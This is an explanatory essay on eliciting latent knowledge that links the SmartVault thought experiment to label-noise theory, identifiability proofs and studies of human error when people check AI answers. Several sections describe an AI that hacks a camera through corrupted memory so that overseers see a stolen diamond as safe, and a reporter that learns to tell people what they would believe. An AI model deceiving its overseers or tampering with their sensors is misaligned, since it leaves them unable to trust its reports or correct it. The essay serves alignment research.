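# Unidentifiable label errors and the human-simulator problem

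## Training on human answers and the two things a model can learn

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people training it cannot observe. The system learns from answers that people supply, which are sometimes wrong. If it reproduces those answers perfectly, it may have learned the facts, or it may have learned what people say about them. Statisticians study a closely related problem called label noise, in which a learner has to recover the correct labels from data where some labels are wrong.

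### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard illustration, the SmartVault, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from theft. It has so many sensors and actuators, in such complicated combinations, that no human knows how to operate it well, so an AI operates it.

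The core of that AI is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record if the AI carried out those actions. People judge whether the outcome shown in predicted footage looks good. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage scores well.

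Nothing in this arrangement refers to the diamond itself, so a sequence of actions that replaces the diamond with a fake, or makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, scores as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors. But they are unwilling to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and partly because they think it dangerous to depend on an ever-growing number of sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

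If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because the camera will no longer show the room, its internal state must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" With a trustworthy reporter, people could reject any plan that ends with the diamond gone, without having to understand how the theft or the tampering worked.

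To train the reporter, people label only easy scenarios. In these scenarios a weak AI operates the vault, so a human can follow everything from the footage and the actions, and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones correctly.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the variables already observed, the network can be used to calculate the probability of any other. They grant that a real model would be far messier. But a predictor could work this way, at least in part, and they want a training method that works however the predictor does.

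A *direct translator* is a reporter that answers with what the predictor's internal state implies, put in human terms. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies learning this mapping from the AI's model of the world to the human's as the core difficulty.

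A *human simulator* is a reporter that answers as a human would after seeing the same observations. It uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Christiano and colleagues describe it as filling in what the human "would believe", whereas the direct translator fills in what the human "should believe".

To produce one tampered video, the AI accesses a single location in computer memory many times in a row. This corrupts neighbouring memory, which is the first step towards taking over the camera. A person can see the accesses in the record of the AI's actions but attaches no importance to them. A robber leaves with the diamond, but the footage shows it on its pedestal.

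The predictor's state contains the corrupted memory, the false picture and the empty pedestal. The direct translator maps the empty pedestal to the human's variable for the diamond's location and answers "No". The human simulator extracts the footage and the list of actions. A person given these would see a diamond and nothing alarming, so the simulator answers "Yes".

The two answers can differ even when the human is less gullible. Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case. Given the strange memory accesses, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond. The human, who does not know what the accesses do, assigns 1% to each. If the footage then shows the diamond safe, the probability that it is really there is about 2% on the predictor's figures and about 50% on the human's, because the human considered the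 two explanations equally likely.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a contest for proposed solutions, describes two worlds that show the contrast most clearly. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and a hacked camera makes it appear safe. The observations are identical, so the human simulator gives the same answer to every question in both worlds.

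Christiano and colleagues also work out a version of the problem in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor assigns probabilities to whole histories of the grid. Human observers see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects that drift, flicker or stay put. To find the probability that a certain object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories in which the corresponding pattern of cells appears there. The human simulator computes the counts that each history would produce and reports what an observer would infer from them. Both are well-defined functions of the same internal state, so the problem does not depend on vagueness about diamonds or beliefs.

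On the easy scenarios, where people make no mistakes, the two functions give the same answers. Both therefore achieve the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and which one training would select depends on the training method. The functions give different answers when a stronger AI finds plans that people cannot see through.

The same pattern can occur outside the vault example. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer will say. These predictions differ only on code with failures too subtle for the engineer to catch. They call a model that predicts the verdicts an "evaluation simulator",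 because the feedback need not come from a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a study of language models trained under oversight of varying quality, still uses the original terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" to introduce the problem.

### The vault in statistical notation

This section uses a single question, "Is the diamond still in the room?" An item x is what the reporter receives for one scenario, which is the predictor's internal state, with the footage and actions included. The true label Y is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is not. The human label Ỹ is the answer, also 1 or 0, that a person gives based on the footage and actions. Training uses x and Ỹ, but never Y. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened, so we can safely assume that Y exists.

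Two probabilities describe the labels for an item:

- the clean posterior, η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x), is the probability that the diamond is there;
- the observed posterior, η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | x), is the probability that the human says it is.

Two noise rates describe the human's errors:

- ρ₁(x) = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, x) is the chance that the human says the diamond has gone when it is there;
- ρ₀(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, x) is the chance that the human says it is there when it has gone.

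Apart from small changes of symbol, this is the notation of Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, who connect the four quantities in one equation:

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) · η(x) + ρ₀(x) · (1 − η(x)).

A human can say "Yes" in two ways. Either the diamond is there and the human gets it right, which is the first term, or the diamond has gone and the human gets it wrong, which is the second. Some invented figures show the equation at work:

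| Scenario | η(x) | ρ₁(x) | ρ₀(x) | η̃(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has touched the vault | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.932 |
| Clumsy tampering, such as a photograph taped over the lens | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.068 |
| Perfect tampering | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the two upper rows, the human's answer tracks the diamond with a little noise. In the bottom row, the human says "Yes" whether or not the diamond is there, so η(x) could take any value without changing η̃(x). Menon and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the two noise rates sum to 1. They exclude this case by assuming the sum is below 1 for every item, so that each label carries at least some information about the truth, but perfectly tampered footage violates that assumption.

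Much of label-noise theory assumes that noise rates are the same for all items with the same true label. In the vault example, this would mean that perfect tampering fools people only as often as a photograph taped over the lens. When the rates vary with the item, the noise is *instance-dependent*. (Menon and colleagues use this term only when ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) are equal and below one half; here it has a broader meaning.) A labelling error is *systematic* if one can predict it from the item, so that repeating the question does not remove it. A second look will probably help someone who misread the screen, but someone deceived by a hacked camera will give the same wrong answer every time.

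Instance-dependent noise can come from ordinary human mistakes. Menon and colleagues also study a model in which errors are most common where the truth is most uncertain, with η(x) near one half. They consider this a reasonable picture of human annotation, since people make more mistakes on harder items. Tampering can instead cause errors where the truth is nearly certain. The predictor's state may leave hardly any doubt that the diamond is gone, while the case looks easy to the human, who almost certainly gets it wrong.

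Of the two reporters, the human simulator computes η̃(x), the forecast of the human's answer, and the direct translator computes the predictor's best estimate of η(x), so it is wrong when the predictor is wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the system considers most probable. They prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information to settle the question is honest exactly when it is truthful. For such a system, the difference between η(x) and the predictor's estimate of it can be ignored.

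### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one value that it could have. Sample size does not affect identifiability, because the definition already assumes unlimited data. Suppose a shopkeeper can only weigh two parcels together. A thousand weighings will give a very precise total but won't show how much each parcel weighs. If the shopkeeper can assume that the parcels weigh the same, the total determines both weights, but the results are only reliable if that assumption is true.

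In the vault, the observed data are pairs of x and Ỹ. With enough pairs, one can determine η̃(x) by counting how often people say "Yes" to scenarios of a given kind, but this does not determine η(x). If people say "Yes" to 95% of some class of scenarios, the diamond may be there in 95% of them and people may always be right, or it may be there in none of them and the tampering may fool people 95% of the time. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) gives a similar small numerical example, in which two different distributions of items and true labels produce identical observed data when the noise rates can depend on both the item and its true label.

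Assumptions can restore identifiability. According to the same work, constant noise rates are identifiable if the true labels follow a logistic model, a standard formula for how a probability depends on an item's features, but slight departures from the formula can produce very different estimates of the rates. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even constant rates are unidentifiable without some further structure. Collecting more labels per item can also restore identifiability. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) derives a minimum of 2C − 1 labels per item for a question with C possible answers, or three for a yes-or-no question, within its particular model of how labels arise.

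### One worry or two

The claim that the labels do not determine the truth is about what anyone could infer from the data, x and Ỹ, with or without a neural network. The claim that the model will learn to predict the human is about the outcome of training, so it also depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes the method prefer one function among several that fit the data equally well. Is the statistical claim the same worry as the claim about training, or is it weaker or stronger?

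Work on ELK treats label errors in different ways. Christiano and colleagues note that any human mistake in the training data favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake, but they leave the subject to an appendix. They see many plausible ways to reduce or tolerate errors, and expect that a method that found the direct translator on perfect data would still work with a few errors. They consider the inductive bias a harder problem. They contrast their view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an earlier writer on AI risk, who saw the errors themselves as the main obstacle because the best possible predictor of a person's answers has to take the person into account. Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem for evaluators whose mistakes follow a learnable pattern and another for evaluators who make no mistakes in training.

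## Why labels alone cannot reveal which of them are wrong

What labelled data can reveal depends on which factors may affect the error rate. Statisticians commonly distinguish three models of labelling error, each allowing different factors.

In the simplest model, every item x has the same chance of a wrong label, so ρ₁(x) = ρ₀(x) = ρ, where ρ is a constant below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls this random classification noise and describes it as a biased coin toss for each item, which decides whether the learner receives the correct label or its opposite. A person who knows the answer but presses the wrong button one time in twenty makes errors of this kind.

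Class-conditional noise has two error rates, ρ₀ for items whose true answer is "No" and ρ₁ for items whose true answer is "Yes". If a faulty keyboard records one "No" in ten as a "Yes" but never does the reverse, then ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0 for all items. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that neither of these models accounts for the individual item.

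Both of these models are special cases of instance-dependent noise, which the vault requires, because its error rates can vary with the item but don't have to. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) gives the example of a blurred photograph, which people mislabel more often than a sharp one.

### One observed number and three unknowns

The equation that connects the human's answers to the truth, the *mixing equation*, adds the probability of a correct "Yes" to that of a mistaken one:

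η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x))η(x) + ρ₀(x)(1 − η(x)).

Unlimited data determines the left-hand side, but the right-hand side contains three unknowns. A thousand kinds of item give a thousand equations. Under random classification noise, these equations contain 1,001 unknowns, because all the items share one error rate. Under class-conditional noise, they contain 1,002. In both cases, a small extra assumption might make the equations solvable. Under instance-dependent noise, there are 3,000 unknowns, and every new kind of item adds one equation and three unknowns. The imbalance is worse for questions with more possible answers. Zhang and Sugiyama (2021), in *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding*, count K × K noise parameters per item for a question with K answers. Even after accounting for probabilities summing to 1, a question with ten answers has nine observed numbers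 and 99 unknowns per item.

Suppose that people say "Yes" to 70% of the scenarios of some kind, so η̃(x) = 0.7. At least three different worlds would produce this figure:

| World | η(x) | ρ₁(x) | ρ₀(x) | Likelier truth | Wrong "Yes" answers | Wrong "No" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people never err | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | Yes | None | None |
| B: people overlook the diamond | 1 | 0.3 | Any value | Yes | None | All |
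| C: people miss the theft | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | No | 3 in 7 | None |

Cleaning this dataset would mean leaving it unchanged in world A, reversing every "No" in world B, and reversing three-sevenths of the "Yes" answers in world C. The labels alone are not enough to tell which of these is correct.

World C is the most troubling. The diamond is there in 40 of 100 scenarios, and people answer "Yes" in all of them. It is gone in the other 60, and people answer "Yes" in half of those. Only 30 of the 100 answers are wrong, the same number as in world B. But 70 of the answers are "Yes", so a learner that adopts the majority answer for scenarios of this kind will be wrong in 60 of the 100.

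The two error rates in world C sum to 0.5, which meets Menon and colleagues' condition that the sum stay below 1 for every item. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) still adopts this condition, which is meant to keep every label informative about the truth. The labels in world C are informative in this sense, since the chance that the diamond is there is 57% after a "Yes" and zero after a "No". But even when labels are informative, the majority can point to the wrong answer.

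The condition ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x) < 1 excludes no value of η(x), as long as people sometimes say "Yes" and sometimes "No". If η(x) is below η̃(x), the equation holds with ρ₁(x) = 0 and ρ₀(x) = (η̃(x) − η(x))/(1 − η(x)). If η(x) is above η̃(x), it holds with ρ₀(x) = 0 and ρ₁(x) = (η(x) − η̃(x))/η(x). The sum is below 1 in both cases. Without the condition, a simpler choice is to have the human say "Yes" with probability η̃(x) whatever the truth is. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) uses this choice to show that any clean posterior can accompany any observed one.

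When everybody says "Yes", η̃(x) = 1, and requiring a sum below 1 does narrow the solutions, leaving only η(x) = 1. Someone who applied this assumption to perfectly tampered footage would wrongly conclude from the unanimous answers that the diamond was certainly there.

### The labeler who is always right

World A generalises to any dataset, because the equation holds whenever η(x) = η̃(x) and both error rates are zero for every item. The hypothesis that people never make mistakes therefore fits any set of answers perfectly.

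A finite list of labels does not reveal which of them are wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) describes the errors in a dataset as a list of flips, with a 1 for each wrong label and a 0 for each correct one. Reversing the flipped labels gives the true ones. Twenty yes-or-no labels have 2²⁰ possible lists of flips, or slightly more than a million, including the list with no flips. Each yields a different set of true labels. Estimating how likely each label is to be wrong requires a noise model and prior probabilities, which must come from somewhere other than the labels.

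The possibility that the labeler is always right also makes assumptions about noise hard to check. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reviews several assumptions that researchers use to make the error rates identifiable, such as constant rates or an upper limit on them, and notes that these are hard to verify from noisy data alone. A labeler who never errs has error rates of zero, which are constant, equal and within any upper limit. Such a labeler is consistent with every dataset, so no dataset can contradict the assumption that the rates have these properties.

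### A bound that more data does not lower

The ambiguity sets a lower bound on every learner's error. To show this, let D be a set of items with total probability ε, and suppose that people sometimes answer "Yes" and sometimes "No" to each item. We can then construct two worlds.

- In world 1, the true answer is "Yes" for every item in D. People wrongly say "No" at the rate ρ₁(x) = 1 − η̃(x), and ρ₀(x) = 0.
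- In world 2, the true answer is "No" for every item in D. People wrongly say "Yes" at the rate ρ₀(x) = η̃(x), and ρ₁(x) = 0.

The two worlds are identical outside D, and every item is equally common in both. By the mixing equation, people also say "Yes" to each item equally often in both. Any dataset, whatever its size, is therefore equally probable in both worlds.

A learner is any procedure, possibly with some randomness, that turns a dataset into a function f that answers "Yes" or "No" for each item. Whatever f answers for an item in D, it is wrong in one world and right in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore satisfy

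err₁(f) + err₂(f) ≥ ε.

This holds for every function the learner could produce. The datasets have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner produces each function with the same probability in both, and its expected error rates also sum to at least ε. Therefore every learner, however many labels it gets, has an expected error rate of at least ε/2 in at least one of the worlds.

Suppose D consists of vault scenarios with an unusual pattern of memory accesses, that these make up 10% of all scenarios, and that people say "Yes" to 95% of them. A learner that always answers "Yes" on D makes no errors there in world 1 but errs on 10% of all scenarios in world 2. If it always answers "No" on D, it errs on 10% of all scenarios in world 1 and makes no errors on D in world 2. Answering by coin toss on D leads to errors on 5% of all scenarios in either world, and no learner can guarantee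 a lower error rate across both.

This style of proof long predates the current interest in label noise. Diochnos calls it the "method of induced distributions" and illustrates it with a theorem by the computer scientists Kearns and Li about a more powerful adversary, which can replace both the item and its label at random moments. If it can do so at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε. At that rate, the adversary can match the honest examples from a disputed region of probability ε with an equal number of false ones, so the labels in the region are evenly split. For a target error of 10%, the adversary needs to control about 9% of the examples. Random classification noise, by comparison, still permits learning at any rate below one half.

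### Minimax bounds

The worlds in the proof are extreme, because people are consistently unreliable on D. Im and Grigas asked whether learning from noisy labels becomes possible under easier conditions. They measured excess risk, which is how much more often a learned classifier errs than the best possible classifier, which knows η(x) for every item. Their result is a *minimax* bound, meaning that it concerns the learner whose worst case is least bad.

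They assume that the two error rates sum to at most ρ for every item, where ρ is below 1, and that not too many items have a true answer that is nearly, but not quite, a toss-up. They also assume that each answer has at least one *anchor point*, an item that occurs with positive probability and whose true label is certain. Even under these assumptions, the worst-case excess risk is at least ρ/16 for any number of labels. Their abstract describes ρ as the average noise rate, but in the theorem it is an upper limit that applies to every item, so a labeler who is usually reliable but does badly on a few items has a high ρ.

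An anchor point is an item whose true answer is certain. If the error rates are constant and the true answer to an item is certainly "Yes", the share of people who answer "No" to it is ρ₁, which is also the rate for all other items. If the rates vary, an anchor point reveals the error rate only for itself. Im and Grigas use this in their proof, which has three items. One is certainly "Yes", one is certainly "No", and the third, which has three-quarters of the probability, is in dispute. With ρ = 0.4, the true answer to the disputed item is "Yes" with probability 0.625 in one world, where people miss a true "Yes" 20% of the time. In the other world, the probability is 0.375, and people miss a true "No" 20% of the time. In both worlds, exactly half of the human answers to the disputed item are "Yes".

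The constant 1/16 is not the best possible, because Im and Grigas derive it from a general inequality that is loose for two worlds. Any answer to the disputed item is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds, so the simpler argument gives 3ρ/16 for the same example. Im and Grigas also prove an upper bound for the most naive method, which treats the labels as correct and picks the function in some class that disagrees with the fewest labels. Its excess risk over the best function in that class is at most 3ρ plus a term that shrinks with more data. The bounds ρ/16 and 3ρ are far apart, but both are proportional to ρ. Im and Grigas conclude that without further assumptions, more sophisticated methods of correcting for noise cannot improve on this rate.

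A cap on the noise rates is a rather blunt measure of how misleading the labels are, because frequent errors may be harmless. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with the *relative signal strength*. For a yes-or-no question this is

(η̃(x) − ½)/(η(x) − ½), or zero if the ratio is negative.

This quantity compares how strongly the human answers lean towards "Yes" or "No" with how strongly the truth does. It is 1 in world A, 0.4 in world B and zero in world C. Apart from ties, it is zero exactly where the majority human answer is the one less likely to be true.

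Suppose the signal strength exceeds some positive number κ on all but a fraction ε of the items. Zhu and colleagues prove that the worst-case excess risk is then at least ε/2 plus a term of order 1/(κ√n), where n is the number of labels. As n grows, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving the ε/2 floor from the two-world proof. With K possible answers, the floor is ε(K − 1)/K, because a blind guess is right only one time in K.

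They also show that the naive method comes close to this limit of ε/2, with an excess risk of at most ε plus a vanishing term. The difference between ε/2 and ε matters for the vault. A learner that knew which items carried no signal could guess on those and be right half the time, but one that doesn't know follows the labels everywhere and may be wrong on all of those items.

The fraction ε can be much smaller than the proportion of wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that ε is at most 4% for a collection of photographs in which 40% of the human labels are wrong, though they needed correct labels to make the estimate.

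### Constant error rates can also hide the truth

Labels can be insufficient even when error rates are the same for every item, if those rates are unknown. Bakshi and Maity (2023) study this case in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*. For a yes-or-no question, they assume that the error rates sum to less than 1 and that the learner knows what proportion of the true answers are "Yes". They prove that the data determines the likelier answer for every item only if there are exactly two possible answers and both are equally common.

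If the error rates are constant, the true answer is more likely to be "Yes" than "No" when η̃(x) exceeds (1 + ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2. The learner needs this threshold but can't calculate it from the formula without knowing the rates. If half of the true answers are "Yes", the threshold equals the overall proportion of human "Yes" answers, so the learner can find it by counting. For any other proportion of true "Yes" answers, the two quantities differ.

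An invented example shows how this can fail. The diamond is present in 80% of scenarios, and a fifth of all scenarios happen at night. People say "Yes" to 50% of the night scenarios and 75% of the daytime ones. One explanation is that people never miss a theft but overlook the diamond one time in eight, so ρ₀ = 0 and ρ₁ = 0.125. The diamond is then present on 57% of nights and 86% of days. Another explanation is that people miss half of all thefts and overlook the diamond one time in four, so ρ₀ = 0.5 and ρ₁ = 0.25. The diamond is then never present at night and always present during the day. Both explanations have constant rates that sum to less than 1, and both have the diamond present in 80% of scenarios overall, but the correct label for a night scenario is probably "Yes" under the first and always "No" under the second.

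If we assume that anchor points (scenarios with a certain answer) exist, the second explanation must be the right one, because the first has none. But we cannot tell from the labels whether that assumption is true. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* describes a general way to construct pairs of explanations that fit the same labels, by mixing a few items of one class into the distribution of the other and adjusting the noise rates to compensate.

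With three or more possible answers, Bakshi and Maity's result holds even if all the answers are equally common. Their proof swaps three of the answers in a cycle, which leaves the proportions unchanged, and adjusts the error rates to match. This part of the result depends on a very permissive condition on the noise. In at least one of the two worlds the proof compares, there is a question type whose true answer people do not give more often than every other answer. Assuming that the correct answer is always the most frequent label would rule out this pair of worlds.

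### What an error rate below one half buys

The prospects improve considerably if people are equally likely to make either mistake about any given item. Write ρ(x) for the common rate. The mixing equation becomes

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ(x))η(x) + ρ(x)(1 − η(x)) = ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))η(x).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x))(η(x) − ½).

If ρ(x) is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, so η̃(x) and η(x) lie on the same side of one half. Noise makes the human answers more evenly divided than the true labels, but the more likely label stays the same. This holds even if the rate varies from item to item and is unknown.

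This does not recover η(x) itself. If people say "Yes" 70% of the time, the true probability could be anything from 0.7, with no errors, to 1, with an error rate of 0.3. Other assumptions leave different ranges for the same item:

| Assumption | Possible values of η(x) when η̃(x) = 0.7 | Likelier truth |
|---|---|---|
| The two rates sum to less than 1 | 0 to 1 | Unknown |
| Each rate is below one half | Above 0.4, up to 1 | Unknown |
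| The two rates sum to at most 0.2 | 0.625 to 0.875 | Yes |
| The rates are equal and below one half | 0.7 to 1 | Yes |
| Each rate is below one half and the truth is certain | 1 | Yes |

In general, when most people say "Yes", a ceiling on the sum of the rates is enough to determine which answer is more likely to be true if the ceiling is below 2η̃(x) − 1, which is 0.4 in this case. The more evenly people are split, the lower the ceiling must be. At an even split, no positive ceiling is low enough, which is why Im and Grigas's disputed item has η̃(x) = 0.5.

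Earlier researchers had shown that if error rates are equal and below one half, the more likely true label is still the more likely one after errors are introduced. Zhu and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary if the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of true labels. If the true answer to each item is certain, the error rates can differ as long as each is below one half.

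That weaker requirement helps to explain a result in Diochnos's survey. In *malicious classification noise*, an adversary gets to choose each example's label with a fixed probability below one half. If the true answers follow a fixed rule and the learner considers a class of functions containing that rule, the naive method needs no more data than under random flips. The adversary does not choose which items it can mislabel, so it cannot make wrong labels the majority for any item. Diochnos contrasts this with *poisoning*, where the adversary chooses which examples to alter, and even a modest number of changes can make the naive method fail catastrophically. A hacked camera is closer to poisoning, because it concentrates the errors on the scenarios where the thief needs them.

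A low average error rate therefore offers little protection against systematic errors. Suppose that people give 50 wrong answers about 1,000 scenarios. If each scenario has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, then 1 − 2ρ(x) = 0.9 and the labels are almost as good as the truth. But if the 50 wrong answers are for the 50 tampered scenarios, then ρ₀(x) = 1 for those scenarios, which breaks the condition that each rate be below one half.

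Recent work still relies on such conditions. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* assumes that every label is more likely to be right than wrong. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) allows the noise to vary with the item but assumes that it is "diagonal-dominant", which Zhu and colleagues define to mean that the correct answer is always the most probable label. *MIND* (2026) calls non-identifiability a core challenge of instance-dependent noise. To address it, the paper assumes that a set of basic error patterns generates the mistakes, and that each pattern shows clearly in some items in the model's learned feature space.

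Zhang and Sugiyama build the condition into their model. They assume that noise can reduce the confidence of a prediction but not change which answer is most probable, because with a more flexible noise model the classifier's output "could be arbitrary". This assumption is sensible for tired or careless annotators looking at photographs. For the vault, it means assuming that no tampering ever fools most people.

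Another way to restrict the possible worlds is to connect the true labels to the items themselves. Yao and colleagues assume that the true label is one of the causes of the image, as a house number is a cause of a photograph of it, so that images with the same label form a recognisable group. The unlabelled images then help locate the boundaries between groups. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the method still needs some reliable labels to determine which label belongs to each group.

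### What the bound leaves open

The two-world bound holds for every learner, so it can't be used to predict what a particular learner will do. In the scenarios with strange memory accesses, people say "Yes" 95% of the time. If the thief has taken the diamond in all of them, a learner that reports the majority answer is always wrong, while one that answers "No" whenever the predictor's state contains corrupted memory is always right. The second learner would always be wrong if the diamond were safe and the labels were the same. Both learners are consistent with the bound because its proof assumes nothing about a learner's training or inductive bias.

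## From predictable human errors to a model that predicts the human

The two-world bound shows that no learner can reliably find the wrong labels, but it doesn't show what a trained model will learn instead of the truth. The argument that it will learn to predict the labeler has five premises. The first four concern the labels and the training loss, and together they imply that predicting people's mistakes fits the data better than telling the truth. The fifth, which is the hardest to establish, concerns the mechanism behind the predictions.

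### 1. Labels record what people conclude from what they see

The labeler in the vault example watches the footage, reads the list of actions and answers "Yes" or "No". The diamond can affect that answer only through what the labeler sees. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes agents that learned video games from human feedback, and says that they do only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. This dependence can be useful, as when OpenAI used feedback to train an agent in a racing game to keep level with the other cars instead of passing them for points. But when people's judgments replace the game's score as the target, their errors become part of the target too.

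The premise is false where labels bypass human judgment, such as when they come from a pressure sensor under the diamond or a program that tests code. Sensors and tests also have blind spots, so the same argument can apply to them in place of the human labeler. The reliability of human labels depends heavily on what the labelers can observe. A guard who opens the vault and picks up the diamond also draws a conclusion from observations, but a hacked camera cannot change those observations.

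### 2. Some of their errors are predictable from the item

The premise requires that human mistakes be predictable from the item itself, both when a mistake is likely and which way it will go. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers recent evidence from people who were checking an AI system's answers.

They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first used a slider to show how probable they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted the slider. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question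 online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. About half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Someone who skipped the research and copied every GPT-4 answer would have done at least as well as either group.

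On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, reading its answer made participants more confident in it, and so did doing research meant to test it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants' written explanations fit this account, as many treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as a reason to trust it. One wrote that the research had not settled a legal question and that there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research still helped somewhat, because participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

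These errors are predictable in two ways. They lean towards an answer included in the item, so the labels can already be forecast usefully by assuming that people come to agree with GPT-4. They also depend more on the question than on the person. Recchia and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the log odds that participants gave to the correct answer, and found a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions but only 0.29 between participants. Some of the variation between questions exists because some are harder in general, but a second participant would often have made the same mistake as the first.

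People also err by rejecting a model's correct answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered similar questions after conversing with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time and people with access to it only 69%, so they must have rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people on their own. On factual questions, they found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers, and that people did best when they did not converse with the model. They suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model otherwise. That strategy works well while people know things the model doesn't, but it stops providing any check as the model improves.

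The participants were not experts, the questions had only two answers, and the procedures were simple. Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results reveal little about more elaborate ways of helping people check AI systems. But the premise requires only that some errors be predictable, and the participants' errors were. It remains unclear what share of the errors in real training data is predictable.

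### The objection from massive label noise

A well-known experiment seems to show that neural networks can tolerate far worse labels than these. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image-recognition networks on datasets in which wrong labels greatly outnumbered right ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network still identified 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set after training with 100 random labels for each correct one. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, the best network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

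Counting the labels explains how this is possible. Suppose that each picture of a 1 has one correct label and 20 labels drawn at random from the ten digits. On average, each digit gets two of the random labels, so the digit 1 gets three labels in total. Although 18 of the 21 labels are wrong, the right answer is still the most common. With 100 random labels instead of 20, the digit 1 gets 11 labels on average and every other digit gets 10.

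A narrow lead takes more data to detect. Rolnick and colleagues found that a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. But given enough data, the random errors roughly cancel out and leave a small signal in favour of the right digit.

The errors cancel only because they point in different directions. If some of the 18 wrong labels change from other digits to 7, the number of errors stays the same but the lead disappears:

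| The 18 wrong labels | Labels saying 1 | Labels saying 7 | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over nine digits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One more says 7 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Two more say 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All say 7 | 3 | 18 | 7 |

Rolnick and colleagues tested the first part of this range. Using 20 noisy labels for each correct one, they gradually made one wrong digit more common until it was as common as the right digit. Accuracy stayed close to what it had been with evenly spread errors until the two digits were almost equally common. They did not test cases where the wrong digit was more common than the right one.

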